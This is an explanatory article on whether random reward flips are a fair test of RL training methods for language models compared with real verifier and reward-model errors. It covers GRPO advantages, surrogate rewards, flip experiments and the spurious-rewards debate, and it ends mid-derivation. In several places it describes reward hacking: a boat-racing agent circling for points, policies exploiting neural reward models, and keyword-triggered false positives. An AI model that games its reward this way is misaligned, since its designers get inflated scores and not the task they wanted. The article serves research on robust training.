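# Random Reward Corruption and Real Reward Model Errors as Tests of Robustness

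## Two ways to test training against a wrong reward

Reinforcement learning gives a model's behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to turn large language models into assistants and problem solvers. A long-standing weakness of the technique is that the reward can be wrong. An answer checker may reject a correct solution because of its notation, and a model that grades essays may give longer ones higher marks.

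Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to tolerate such mistakes, and they test them in two ways. Often they corrupt a correct reward themselves, typically by flipping some share of the scores at random. In the other test, they train against a reward that already contains errors and judge the result by a score they trust more. Success on the first test may not predict success on the second.

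### The policy and the source of its reward

The model being trained is called the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from all of an agent's past actions and observations to a probability distribution over its next action. For a language model, this amounts to a rule for responding to prompts.

Most useful tasks don't come with a score the way video games do, so somebody has to build one. Leike and colleagues propose training a second model, called a reward model, on people's feedback to capture what they want, and then training the policy to achieve it. The reward model's training data usually consist of preference labels, which record which of two outputs an annotator preferred. The annotator can be an AI. For the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness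 on 66,000 pairs of answers that one of its earlier models had compared.

When an answer can be checked, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, such as a script that compares a final answer with an answer key, a set of tests for a piece of code, or a language model acting as judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this kind of training. An early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained this way with only rule-based rewards for correctness and format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

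Reward models and verifiers both stand in for the true reward, which is the score that reflects what the designer wants. The score that training actually uses is called the proxy reward. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count reward models, AI judges and programmatic verifiers as proxies, and they call a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the true reward would. By this definition, some numerical differences between the two rewards don't matter. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly.

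The true reward is also an idealisation. Nobody can compute it outside simple tasks, so experimenters use a gold reward, a more trusted score that they hide from training. This score can come from independently written tests or expert review. Wahi advises stating what such an evaluation measures and not treating it as an oracle.

### How a score becomes a change in behaviour

Many of the experiments on wrong rewards use one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of *G* outputs. The reward source scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with those of the rest of the group:

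$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output *i*, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt, because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group. The DeepSeekMath team used 64 samples per prompt, and the DeepSeek-R1 team used 16.

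Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem, two of them right, and the verifier gives 1 to the right answers and 0 to the others. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, the mean rises to 0.375. The advantage of each right answer drops to +1.29, and that of the accepted wrong answer rises from −0.58 to the same value. If the verifier gave all eight answers the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

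A second term often holds the policy back. The KL penalty is a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its simplest form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

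where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* presents such a penalty as the standard guard against optimising a reward model too hard. Its strength varies a great deal, though. The DeepSeekMath team set $\beta$ to 0.04. The DeepSeek-R1 team set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO, drops the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. Two experiments on wrong rewards can therefore use nearly the same algorithm and still differ in how far they let the policy drift, which makes their results harder to compare than they look.

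### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rewards, and its false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it does not reward. Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of these rates. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that performs at chance, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

Measuring these rates requires first deciding what the true reward is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a correct final answer reached through flawed steps. It counts as a success if the designer cares only about answers, but as a false positive if the designer cares about valid reasoning.

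Reward errors become more serious when a policy gains reward by exploiting them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled endlessly in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets. It earned a high score but lost every race. This is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged.

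Formal definitions of reward hacking are narrower. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, which rules out nearly every proxy anyone would use. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare against a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and they define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Under their definition, a policy that learns a useless trick but otherwise stays as good as before is not hacking. The broader sense counts that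 policy too, and it suits experiments better because a wasted training run is also a failure.

The DeepSeek-R1 team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. To limit the same risk on general tasks, it used reward models only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

### Random or systematic, natural or injected

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random from systematic reward errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is actually right or wrong. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as the output's format or the presence of a keyword. Random errors therefore keep the same false positive and false negative rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors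 can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a checker that wrongly accepts any answer containing a particular 40-digit number has a systematic flaw, but the flaw does not affect training if the policy never writes that number.

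Errors also differ in where they come from. A natural error is a mistake by a real reward model, verifier or annotator, and an injected error is one that a researcher deliberately adds to a correct reward. Where an error comes from is separate from whether it is random, and all four combinations exist. But the usual injected error is random, while natural errors mostly are not. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes real-world noise as often "systematic and ambiguous" rather than purely random.

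Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give a standard example of injected random error. They flip a correct reward with probabilities that depend only on its true value. Egashira and colleagues inject a systematic error by altering a correct checker so that it accepts any output containing a chosen word. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a natural systematic error in checkers built from hand-written rules, which can miss that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle. Purely random natural errors are harder to find, though an annotator's accidental click comes close.

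| | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| **Injected** | Wang, Liu and Li flip a correct reward with fixed probabilities | Egashira and colleagues make a correct checker accept any output with a chosen word |
| **Natural** | An annotator clicks the wrong button | A rule-based checker rejects 0.5π when the answer key has 90° |

### Two checkers with the same error rate

Two hypothetical checkers grade mathematics answers, and both accept every correct one. The coin-flip checker also accepts each wrong answer with 20% probability, whatever it contains. The keyword checker accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a certain word, which appears in 20% of the policy's wrong answers before training.

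An auditor now collects 1,000 outputs from the untrained policy, 400 right and 600 wrong, and runs both checkers on them. Each checker accepts all 400 right answers and about 120 of the wrong ones. Each has a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of zero and a J of 0.8, and judges 88% of the outputs correctly. The two checkers therefore look identical in an audit that reports error rates on fixed outputs.

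Random corruption and real reward model errors can affect a policy differently as it trains, because its outputs change. Huang and colleagues found that some model-based verifiers fine-tuned to judge answers more accurately scored better on a fixed set of outputs, but policies hacked them more easily during training.

### The question

Suppose a researcher flips a correct reward at random 20% of the time, then trains one policy on it with method A and another with method B. Policy A scores higher on the true reward. Should we expect method A to handle a real reward model's errors better than method B?

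The flips are a useful test if A stays ahead under real errors, even if both methods lose far more than they did under flips. They are a poor test if the order changes unpredictably, however carefully the researcher runs them. Anyone choosing a training method for a real reward model or judge needs to know whether the ranking holds, but published studies seldom show this directly. Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

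### Why researchers corrupt rewards on purpose

Synthetic corruption still has advantages. One is that researchers know the correct verdicts, which they need to count a verifier's mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, train models on short Python problems that come with unit tests. They flip test outcomes during training and then score the trained model with the uncorrupted tests, so they can measure any loss against a clean baseline.

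Injection also lets an experimenter set the error rate exactly and change one thing at a time, which is not possible with real verifiers. When Plesner and colleagues used two language models of different sizes as judges in place of the unit tests, the rate and the pattern of the errors changed together, and they acknowledge that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

Random flips are also cheaper to use than human annotators or model-based verifiers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, around simulated teachers with various human-like failings because evaluating candidate algorithms quickly with real people would have been prohibitive. Model-based verifiers are cheaper than people, but adding a small one to a rule-based checker lengthened training by 25.7% in one of Huang and colleagues' set-ups. A random flip takes almost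 no computation, and another laboratory can repeat the test by applying the same flips at the same rate to the same task, whereas a panel of annotators is hard to reassemble.

Research on image classifiers faced the same trade-off earlier. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) calls controlled experiments essential for understanding how neural networks learn from bad labels, but reports that previous controlled studies had used only synthetic label errors because suitable datasets were lacking. It introduced a benchmark for running controlled experiments with wrong labels taken from the web.

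Injecting errors, whether random or not, lets researchers know the correct reward and the exact error rate, and repeat the experiment with few resources. Egashira and colleagues' keyword rule is as easy to run and repeat as random flips, and because they also run the correct checker on every output, they can track the false positive rate through training. But injection can't assure researchers that they have picked the right error. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled flips do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. Egashira and colleagues concede that real verifiers may have several failure modes that interact, whereas their own experiments mostly plant one at a time.

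## Benchmarks with random or flipped rewards: how they are built and what they report

Researchers were deliberately corrupting correct rewards before RLVR. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), Wang and colleagues did this in video games and simple control problems. Their motivating examples were faulty robot sensors, human instructors who disagree and attackers who tamper with the reward, but they modelled all of these as random errors.

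### The confusion matrix and the surrogate reward

Suppose the reward can take $M$ values, $R_0$ to $R_{M-1}$. Each entry $c_{j,k}$ of the confusion matrix $C$ is the probability that the agent observes $R_k$ when the true reward is $R_j$. If the only values are 1 and 0, two numbers describe the whole matrix: the probability $e_+$ that a true 1 is observed as 0, and the probability $e_-$ that a true 0 is observed as 1. For a verifier, $e_+$ is the false negative rate and $e_-$ is the false positive rate.

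The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true one. Write $s_1$ for the number that replaces an observed 1, and $s_0$ for the number that replaces an observed 0. They must satisfy

$$(1-e_+)\,s_1 + e_+\,s_0 = 1$$

$$e_-\,s_1 + (1-e_-)\,s_0 = 0$$

The first equation averages over what the agent observes when the true reward is 1, and the second does the same for a true reward of 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives $(1-e_+-e_-)(s_1-s_0)=1$. Putting that back into the second equation gives

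$$s_1 = \frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad s_0 = \frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

If 30% of true 1s are read as 0 and 10% of true 0s are read as 1, the denominator is 0.6, so $s_1 = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and $s_0 = -0.1/0.6 \approx -0.167$. An output whose true reward is 1 receives 1.5 in 70% of cases and −0.167 in the other 30%, which averages to 1.05 − 0.05 = 1. An output whose true reward is 0 receives 1.5 in 10% of cases and −0.167 in the other 90%, which averages to 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

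The denominator is Youden's J, which is also the determinant of the confusion matrix $C$. With more than two reward values, the same reasoning gives $\hat{R} = C^{-1}R$ if $C$ is invertible.

The correction removes the bias but makes each reward less reliable. In the example, the two surrogate values lie 1.67 apart instead of 1, and an output whose true reward is always 1 receives surrogate rewards with a variance of 0.58. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy under surrogate rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with $1/J^2$. This factor is 2.8 in the example and 25 when J is 0.2, and the surrogate is undefined when J is zero.

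In standard GRPO, however, the binary surrogate has no effect when J is positive. Each surrogate is the observed reward minus a constant, divided by J, and GRPO cancels both steps when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Correcting a language model's reward this way therefore also requires changing how the algorithm computes advantages.

A user of the method also needs the confusion matrix, which is rarely known. Wang and colleagues estimate it by collecting many observed rewards for the same situation and action, taking the most common value as the true one, and counting how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward is the same every time and the errors are random. If a sensor misread one situation the same way every time, its wrong value would be the most common, and the estimated matrix would show no error there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge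 that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about the corruption.

### Results on control tasks and Atari games

One of the tasks was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues corrupted the rewards by turning some of them into −1. They set the strength of the corruption with a noise weight ω, which mixes a perfect reward channel (ω = 0) with a pure noise matrix (ω = 1). At ω = 0.7, a standard deep Q-learning agent scored 17.2 when it learned from the corrupted rewards and 185.8 when it learned from surrogate rewards computed with the known matrix. The low score makes sense because, if 70% of steps give −1, the average reward per step is −0.4, and the agent maximizes its total reward by dropping the pole as soon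 as possible.

They also trained agents on Atari games with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO is based on. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, while GRPO uses the group's average. With an estimated matrix, the surrogate raised the average score on five games by 84.6% at ω = 0.1 and by 80.8% at ω = 0.3. Results varied widely between games. At ω = 0.3, the score rose from 920 to 4,094 on Carnival but fell from 409 to 262 on Seaquest. Most settings had only three training runs.

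In some CartPole runs, the agent did better with corrected noisy rewards than with the true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the leftover noise makes the agent explore more.

### Noise that changes which policy is best

For a task that receives a single score of 1 or 0 at the end, random flips can't change which policy is best as long as $J$ is positive. The average observed reward equals $e_-$ plus $J$ times the true success rate, so a policy with a higher true success rate also has a higher average observed reward. This is no longer guaranteed with three or more reward values.

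*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) bases its benchmark on this harder case. Its generalised confusion matrix divides the range of a continuous reward into intervals of equal length. For each reward the agent earns, the benchmark finds its interval, draws a new interval from the corresponding row of the matrix, and shifts the reward by the distance between the two.

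Suppose rewards between 0 and 10 are divided into five intervals of length 2. Action B is better than action A because B always earns 7 and A always earns 5. The matrix does not change rewards in A's interval. It leaves B's reward at 7 in 40% of cases, lowers it to 3 in 30% and lowers it to 1 in the other 30%. The average observed reward for B is then 2.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 4, which is below A's 5, so an agent that learns from the observed rewards without correcting them will choose A.

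The Distributional Reward Critic is a network that learns how often rewards fall in each interval, given the situation, the action and what followed. It then moves each observed reward into the most likely interval. In the example, the most common interval for B is the true one, so the critic shifts an observed 1 or 3 back to 7, and B again has the highest reward. A more general version also estimates the number of intervals and the range of the rewards.

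Chen and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated robots, with three interval counts and four noise levels, for 48 settings in total. The critic scored the highest, or within 5% of the highest, in 44 of them, while the best rival method did so in 11. Under other kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise added to the reward, the general version won or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons and its closest rival in 7.

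The surrogate reward did worse here than in its own benchmark, where it brought large gains. Even with the true confusion matrix, it fell behind plain PPO, which makes no correction, on two of the four robots. Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The method uses only the observed reward and not the situation, and it has a scaling parameter that is hard to set without access to true rewards. They left that parameter at 1 for the robots, so better tuning might have helped. Both benchmarks used random noise, so systematic error does not explain the difference.

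Their results also include a case in which noise helped. On the hopping robot, plain PPO scored 2,123 with clean rewards and 2,699 with Gaussian noise. Anyone who compared methods only under noise would miss that part of every score came from the noise.

### What a single draw flips

A language model usually writes several outputs to each prompt, so an experimenter must decide how many verdicts one random draw will flip.

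*Rate or Fate?* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, with GRPO on about 10,000 programming problems. The policy writes eight programs per problem, and the experiment randomly flips verdicts, with an independent draw for each program. Training uses no KL penalty, and each setting is run five times.

An experimenter can also flip all the verdicts in a group together. If the experimenter chooses at random whether to flip each time a prompt comes up, the prompt's verdicts may be reversed one time and correct the next. If the experimenter chooses only once per prompt, a prompt with reversed verdicts will have them every time the policy returns to it.

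A sign flip reverses every reward in the run. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes such an inverted reward, which is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. It also includes a random reward, which is 1 with 50% probability regardless of the answer.

These choices matter because GRPO compares outputs within a group. In the earlier example of eight answers, the two right ones had an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Flipping every reward in the group reverses the signs, giving −1.73 and +0.58. If independent draws instead flip the rewards of one right answer and one wrong answer, two answers still earn a 1, but one of them is wrong. That wrong answer gets +1.73 and the right answer that lost its reward gets −0.58, so the group contains both correct and incorrect comparisons.

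Plesner and colleagues derive that if all the rewards in a group flip together with probability *p*, the expected advantages are $1-2p$ times the clean ones. They shrink to 80% of their clean values at a flip rate of 10% and to 20% at 40%, but keep the correct sign as long as the rate is below 50%. No such simple rule holds for independent flips, because each flip also changes the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses for the other outputs.

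### Flipping 40% of the questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO with no KL penalty and four outputs per problem. They randomly selected problems and flipped the rewards of all four outputs for each one.

On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the model started at about 5%. Its score peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. When rewards were flipped for 50% of questions, training collapsed. On two harder tests, the scores fluctuated more, and the highest peak came with rewards flipped for 20% of questions.

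Their description does not make clear whether a question kept its flip for the whole run, but this can hardly have affected the scores, because few questions, if any, would have come up twice. They show the first 150 training steps with a batch size of 128, which cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant of flipped rewards. It scored lower than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 score fell to 0 when rewards were flipped for 30% of the questions. Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise holds mainly for models that already reason well. Gupta and Joshi point out that J is still 0.4 at this flip rate, a value at which theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

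Lv and colleagues suspected that the flips did little harm because even a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500. Its score fell later in the run because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after finding the right answer.

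The next experiment replaced the flips with real reward model errors. The rewards came from three versions of a reward model, with 65%, 75% and 85% accuracy, trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of open-ended questions with human-rated answers. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the policy trained with the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons and the policy trained with the 65% version by about 25%.

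A reward model that was wrong in 35% of cases visibly hurt performance, whereas flipping the rewards for 40% of the math questions lowered the score by less than 4 points. The two error rates are not equivalent, because the 65% accurate reward model also gave scores bunched around the middle of the scale, with about a third of the variance of the 85% accurate model. Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of this bunching from that of the lower accuracy.

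The contrast is sharper for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. On mathematics, it ended close to its clean score even with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. Under the real reward models, its answers first grew longer and then shrank to a few words. A reader who had seen only the flip results would not have expected this failure, but it is impossible to say how much of it came from reward errors, because the task also changed and HelpSteer3 offers no correct reward for a clean comparison run.

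### Flipping groups and flipping single outputs

Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they believed that flipping them for single outputs would hardly count as noise. They argued that single-output flips make rewards sparser and slow learning but have little effect on the final score. They reported no experiment on this point, but Plesner and colleagues tested it on code and found the opposite.

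Three unit tests check each program in the experiment. The results form a grid with one row per program and one column per test, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. A single random draw can flip one cell, one row, one column or the whole grid. In each case, any given result has the same chance of being wrong. The table gives the highest validation reward that each of two models reached when this chance was 10%.

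| What one draw flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean reward) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all programs in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all programs in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered validation scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 to 4.6 points for flips applied to programs separately. Plesner and colleagues ran most of these settings only once or twice, and the validation set has 90 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 1.1 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same in both models.

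The whole-group flip experiments on Qwen3 8B used more repetitions and more flip rates. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run at every tested rate from 5% to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower than the clean run at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and performance dropped substantially from 40% on. The confidence intervals are wider than these differences. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the result is compatible both with no harm and with a loss close to that from separate flips.

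Two features of the set-up make whole-group flips look milder than they might elsewhere. First, the training set has only 374 problems and the flips are redrawn each time a problem comes up, so a problem with reversed results in one pass usually has correct ones in the next. Second, programs in the wrong format receive a penalty of 0.25, which the flips do not affect. Qwen3 8B starts at 0.487, partly because many early responses don't finish in the allotted space, and the penalty teaches it to produce a complete program even when the test results are wrong. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot fully separate gains in formatting from gains in programming.

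They also ran an experiment with unequal error rates, and its design shows that error rates alone don't determine how often the policy is pushed the wrong way. One random draw determines whether all correct results in a group are read as failures, and a second determines whether all incorrect results are read as passes. If both happen, the group's advantages reverse. If only one happens, all outputs receive the same reward and the group provides no training signal. With both rates at 20%, 64% of groups keep their correct advantages, 4% have them reversed and 32% provide no signal. The ordinary whole-group flip at 20% keeps 80% and reverses 20%. It therefore reverses five times as many groups, even though both versions have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and average advantages. Swapping the two error rates in this design makes no difference, so the experiment can't show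 whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

*Rate or Fate?* can make that comparison because it flips the reward for each output separately. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 20.8% of problems after training on clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. At a J of zero it learned nothing, and below zero it collapsed.

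In Plesner and colleagues' runs with language models as judges, the policy's best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, about the same as with separate flips at 10%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best reward was 0.704. It came early in the run, and the reward then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. No run with 10% flips showed a similar pattern. Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge, and they do not claim to know what the policy was exploiting, if anything.

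A small check outside programming found almost no difference between clean and noisy rewards. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B went from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, and to 60.3% with rewards flipped in 30% of groups. This is weak evidence of noise tolerance, because the whole gain from training was 6 points, each setting had one run, and the experiment lacked an important comparison, a run with an uninformative reward.

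### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with progressively worse rewards. The correct reward raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points from 49.4%. Rewarding only wrong answers that the model tended to give raised the score by 24.1 points. Assigning rewards of 1 or 0 at random raised it by 21.4 points.

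The result for wrong answers can be explained at least in part. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, and other researchers have since found that some labels of this kind are correct. The result for random rewards is harder to explain, since they contain no information about the task.

Shao and colleagues also tested the same rewards on Llama models and on OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. Random and incorrect rewards improved these models little or made them worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with incorrect rewards, but less reliably with random ones.

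Qwen2.5-Math-7B was unusual in its habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although it could not run any, and these solutions were correct more often than the rest. After training on random rewards, the share rose to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also produced much of the gain without training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

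The advantages produced by a random reward average to zero over many groups, so it is not obvious why such a reward would strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. Clipping ignores further changes once a word's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the output. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it. A word at 90% would have to pass 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its increases but can still stop its decreases. As a result, the policy drifts towards whatever it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write code, which was an effective approach.

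To test whether clipping bias explains the gains from random rewards, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Without clipping, performance no longer improved reliably, though some runs rose or fell by chance. The first version of their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, left the exact mechanism to future work, but the later abstract presents clipping bias as the explanation.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) re-examines this account. According to the paper, clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and a policy can become confident in poor solutions. The paper's training data do not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, which makes one form of contamination less likely, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

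*Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the main rival explanation. It attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that the model saw test material before reinforcement learning, and training with a random reward helps it recall those answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME competition, the random reward raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the correct reward. On the 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

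*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes the same position and looks for the network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, since a model that had learned to solve the questions would produce the same pattern.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines. They argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt. Reported baselines vary widely. Qwen2.5-7B starts at about 5% on MATH-500 in Lv and colleagues' experiments and at 41.6% in those of Shao and colleagues. Much of the 67-point gain that remained when 40% of rewards were flipped may therefore have come from learning to give answers in a format the checker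 could parse.

The dispute is still open, and more than one explanation may be right. Under all of them, some models' scores can rise a lot for reasons unrelated to whether the reward is correct, which matters when comparing training methods under noise.

### A random-reward baseline and a second model family

Suppose a new method trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on heavily flipped rewards and gains 23 points on MATH-500. The correct reward brings 29.1, so the method appears to save 79% of the gain. But a random reward brings 21.4 points in Shao and colleagues' set-up. Only the 7.7 points above that depend on what the reward says about the answers, and the method has saved 1.6 of them, or 21%. The general formula is

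$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score under noise} - \text{score under random reward}}{\text{score under clean reward} - \text{score under random reward}}$$

Two methods that differ greatly in how well they use a noisy reward would also get similar scores in such an experiment, because their scores can differ by at most those 7.7 points. Chance variation between runs could easily decide which method scores higher.

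Some benchmarks already include the missing random-reward baseline because they raise the flip rate to 50%, where the reward carries no information. Lv and colleagues saw training collapse at this rate, and *Rate or Fate?* found no learning at a J of zero, so a random reward does not explain the gains at lower flip rates in those two experiments. A study that stops at 10% or 20% does not rule out that explanation. Another study's result cannot fill this gap, because the effect of a random reward changes with the model and with details such as clipping.

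A purely random reward may also be too weak a baseline. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, it produced no gain, but rewarding stock phrases raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 5% to 70.21%. The policy trained with 40% flips kept 95% of the gain from clean rewards when measured from the starting score, but 32% when measured from the phrase-reward score. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with both a random reward and a reward for format alone.

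They also recommend testing on several models with different pretraining, and the flip experiments support this. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, a flip rate of 30% appeared harmless for Qwen models but appeared to make training fail for Llama-3.1-8B, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. Llama is not fragile in every setting, however. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on code with 10% of groups flipped, its best reward was 0.651, against 0.658 with clean rewards. Training was unstable in both cases, and the clean runs had dropped to 0.505 by the end.

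The spread is similar when each output's reward is flipped independently. Gupta and Joshi report that in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, these flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. When El Mansouri and colleagues turned clipping back on in a short test, the uncorrected method's score rose by about 6 points. A correction that beat the uncorrected method by 5 points without clipping could therefore owe its whole lead to the absence of clipping, which most GRPO users leave on.

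## Why random errors slow learning and systematic errors can redirect it

As noted in the previous section, random flips of a 1-or-0 reward can't change which policy is best while J is positive. The short proof shows exactly where this result fails for systematic errors.

### The identity behind random errors

Write $r^*$ for an output's true reward and $\tilde r$ for its proxy reward. As before, $e_-$ is the false positive rate and $e_+$ the false negative rate. If errors are random, a wrong output earns a 1 with probability $e_-$ and a right output earns a 1 with probability $1-e_+$:

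$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*=0] = e_-, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*=1] = 1-e_+$$

The second value exceeds the first by $1-e_+-e_-$, which is J, so one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_- + J\,r^*$$

Now average over everything a policy writes. If the policy is right with probability $a$, its expected proxy reward is $e_- + J a$.

This last step requires random error because it makes $e_-$ and $J$ the same for every policy, so the expected proxy rewards of two policies can differ only through $a$. If $J$ is positive, the more accurate policy has the higher expected proxy reward. If $J$ is zero, all policies tie. If $J$ is negative, the policy that is wrong most often has the highest expected proxy reward.

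The coin-flip checker from the opening section accepts every right answer and a random 20% of wrong ones, so $e_-$ is 0.2 and J is 0.8. A policy that is right 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The expected reward rises to 0.76 for a policy that is right 70% of the time, and reaches 1 only for a perfect policy.

### The same error rate with a different optimum

The keyword checker has the same error rates before training, so the policy again expects 0.52. But its false positive rate depends on how often the policy's wrong answers contain the word. If a share $f$ of them do, the expected proxy reward is

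$$a + (1-a)\,f$$

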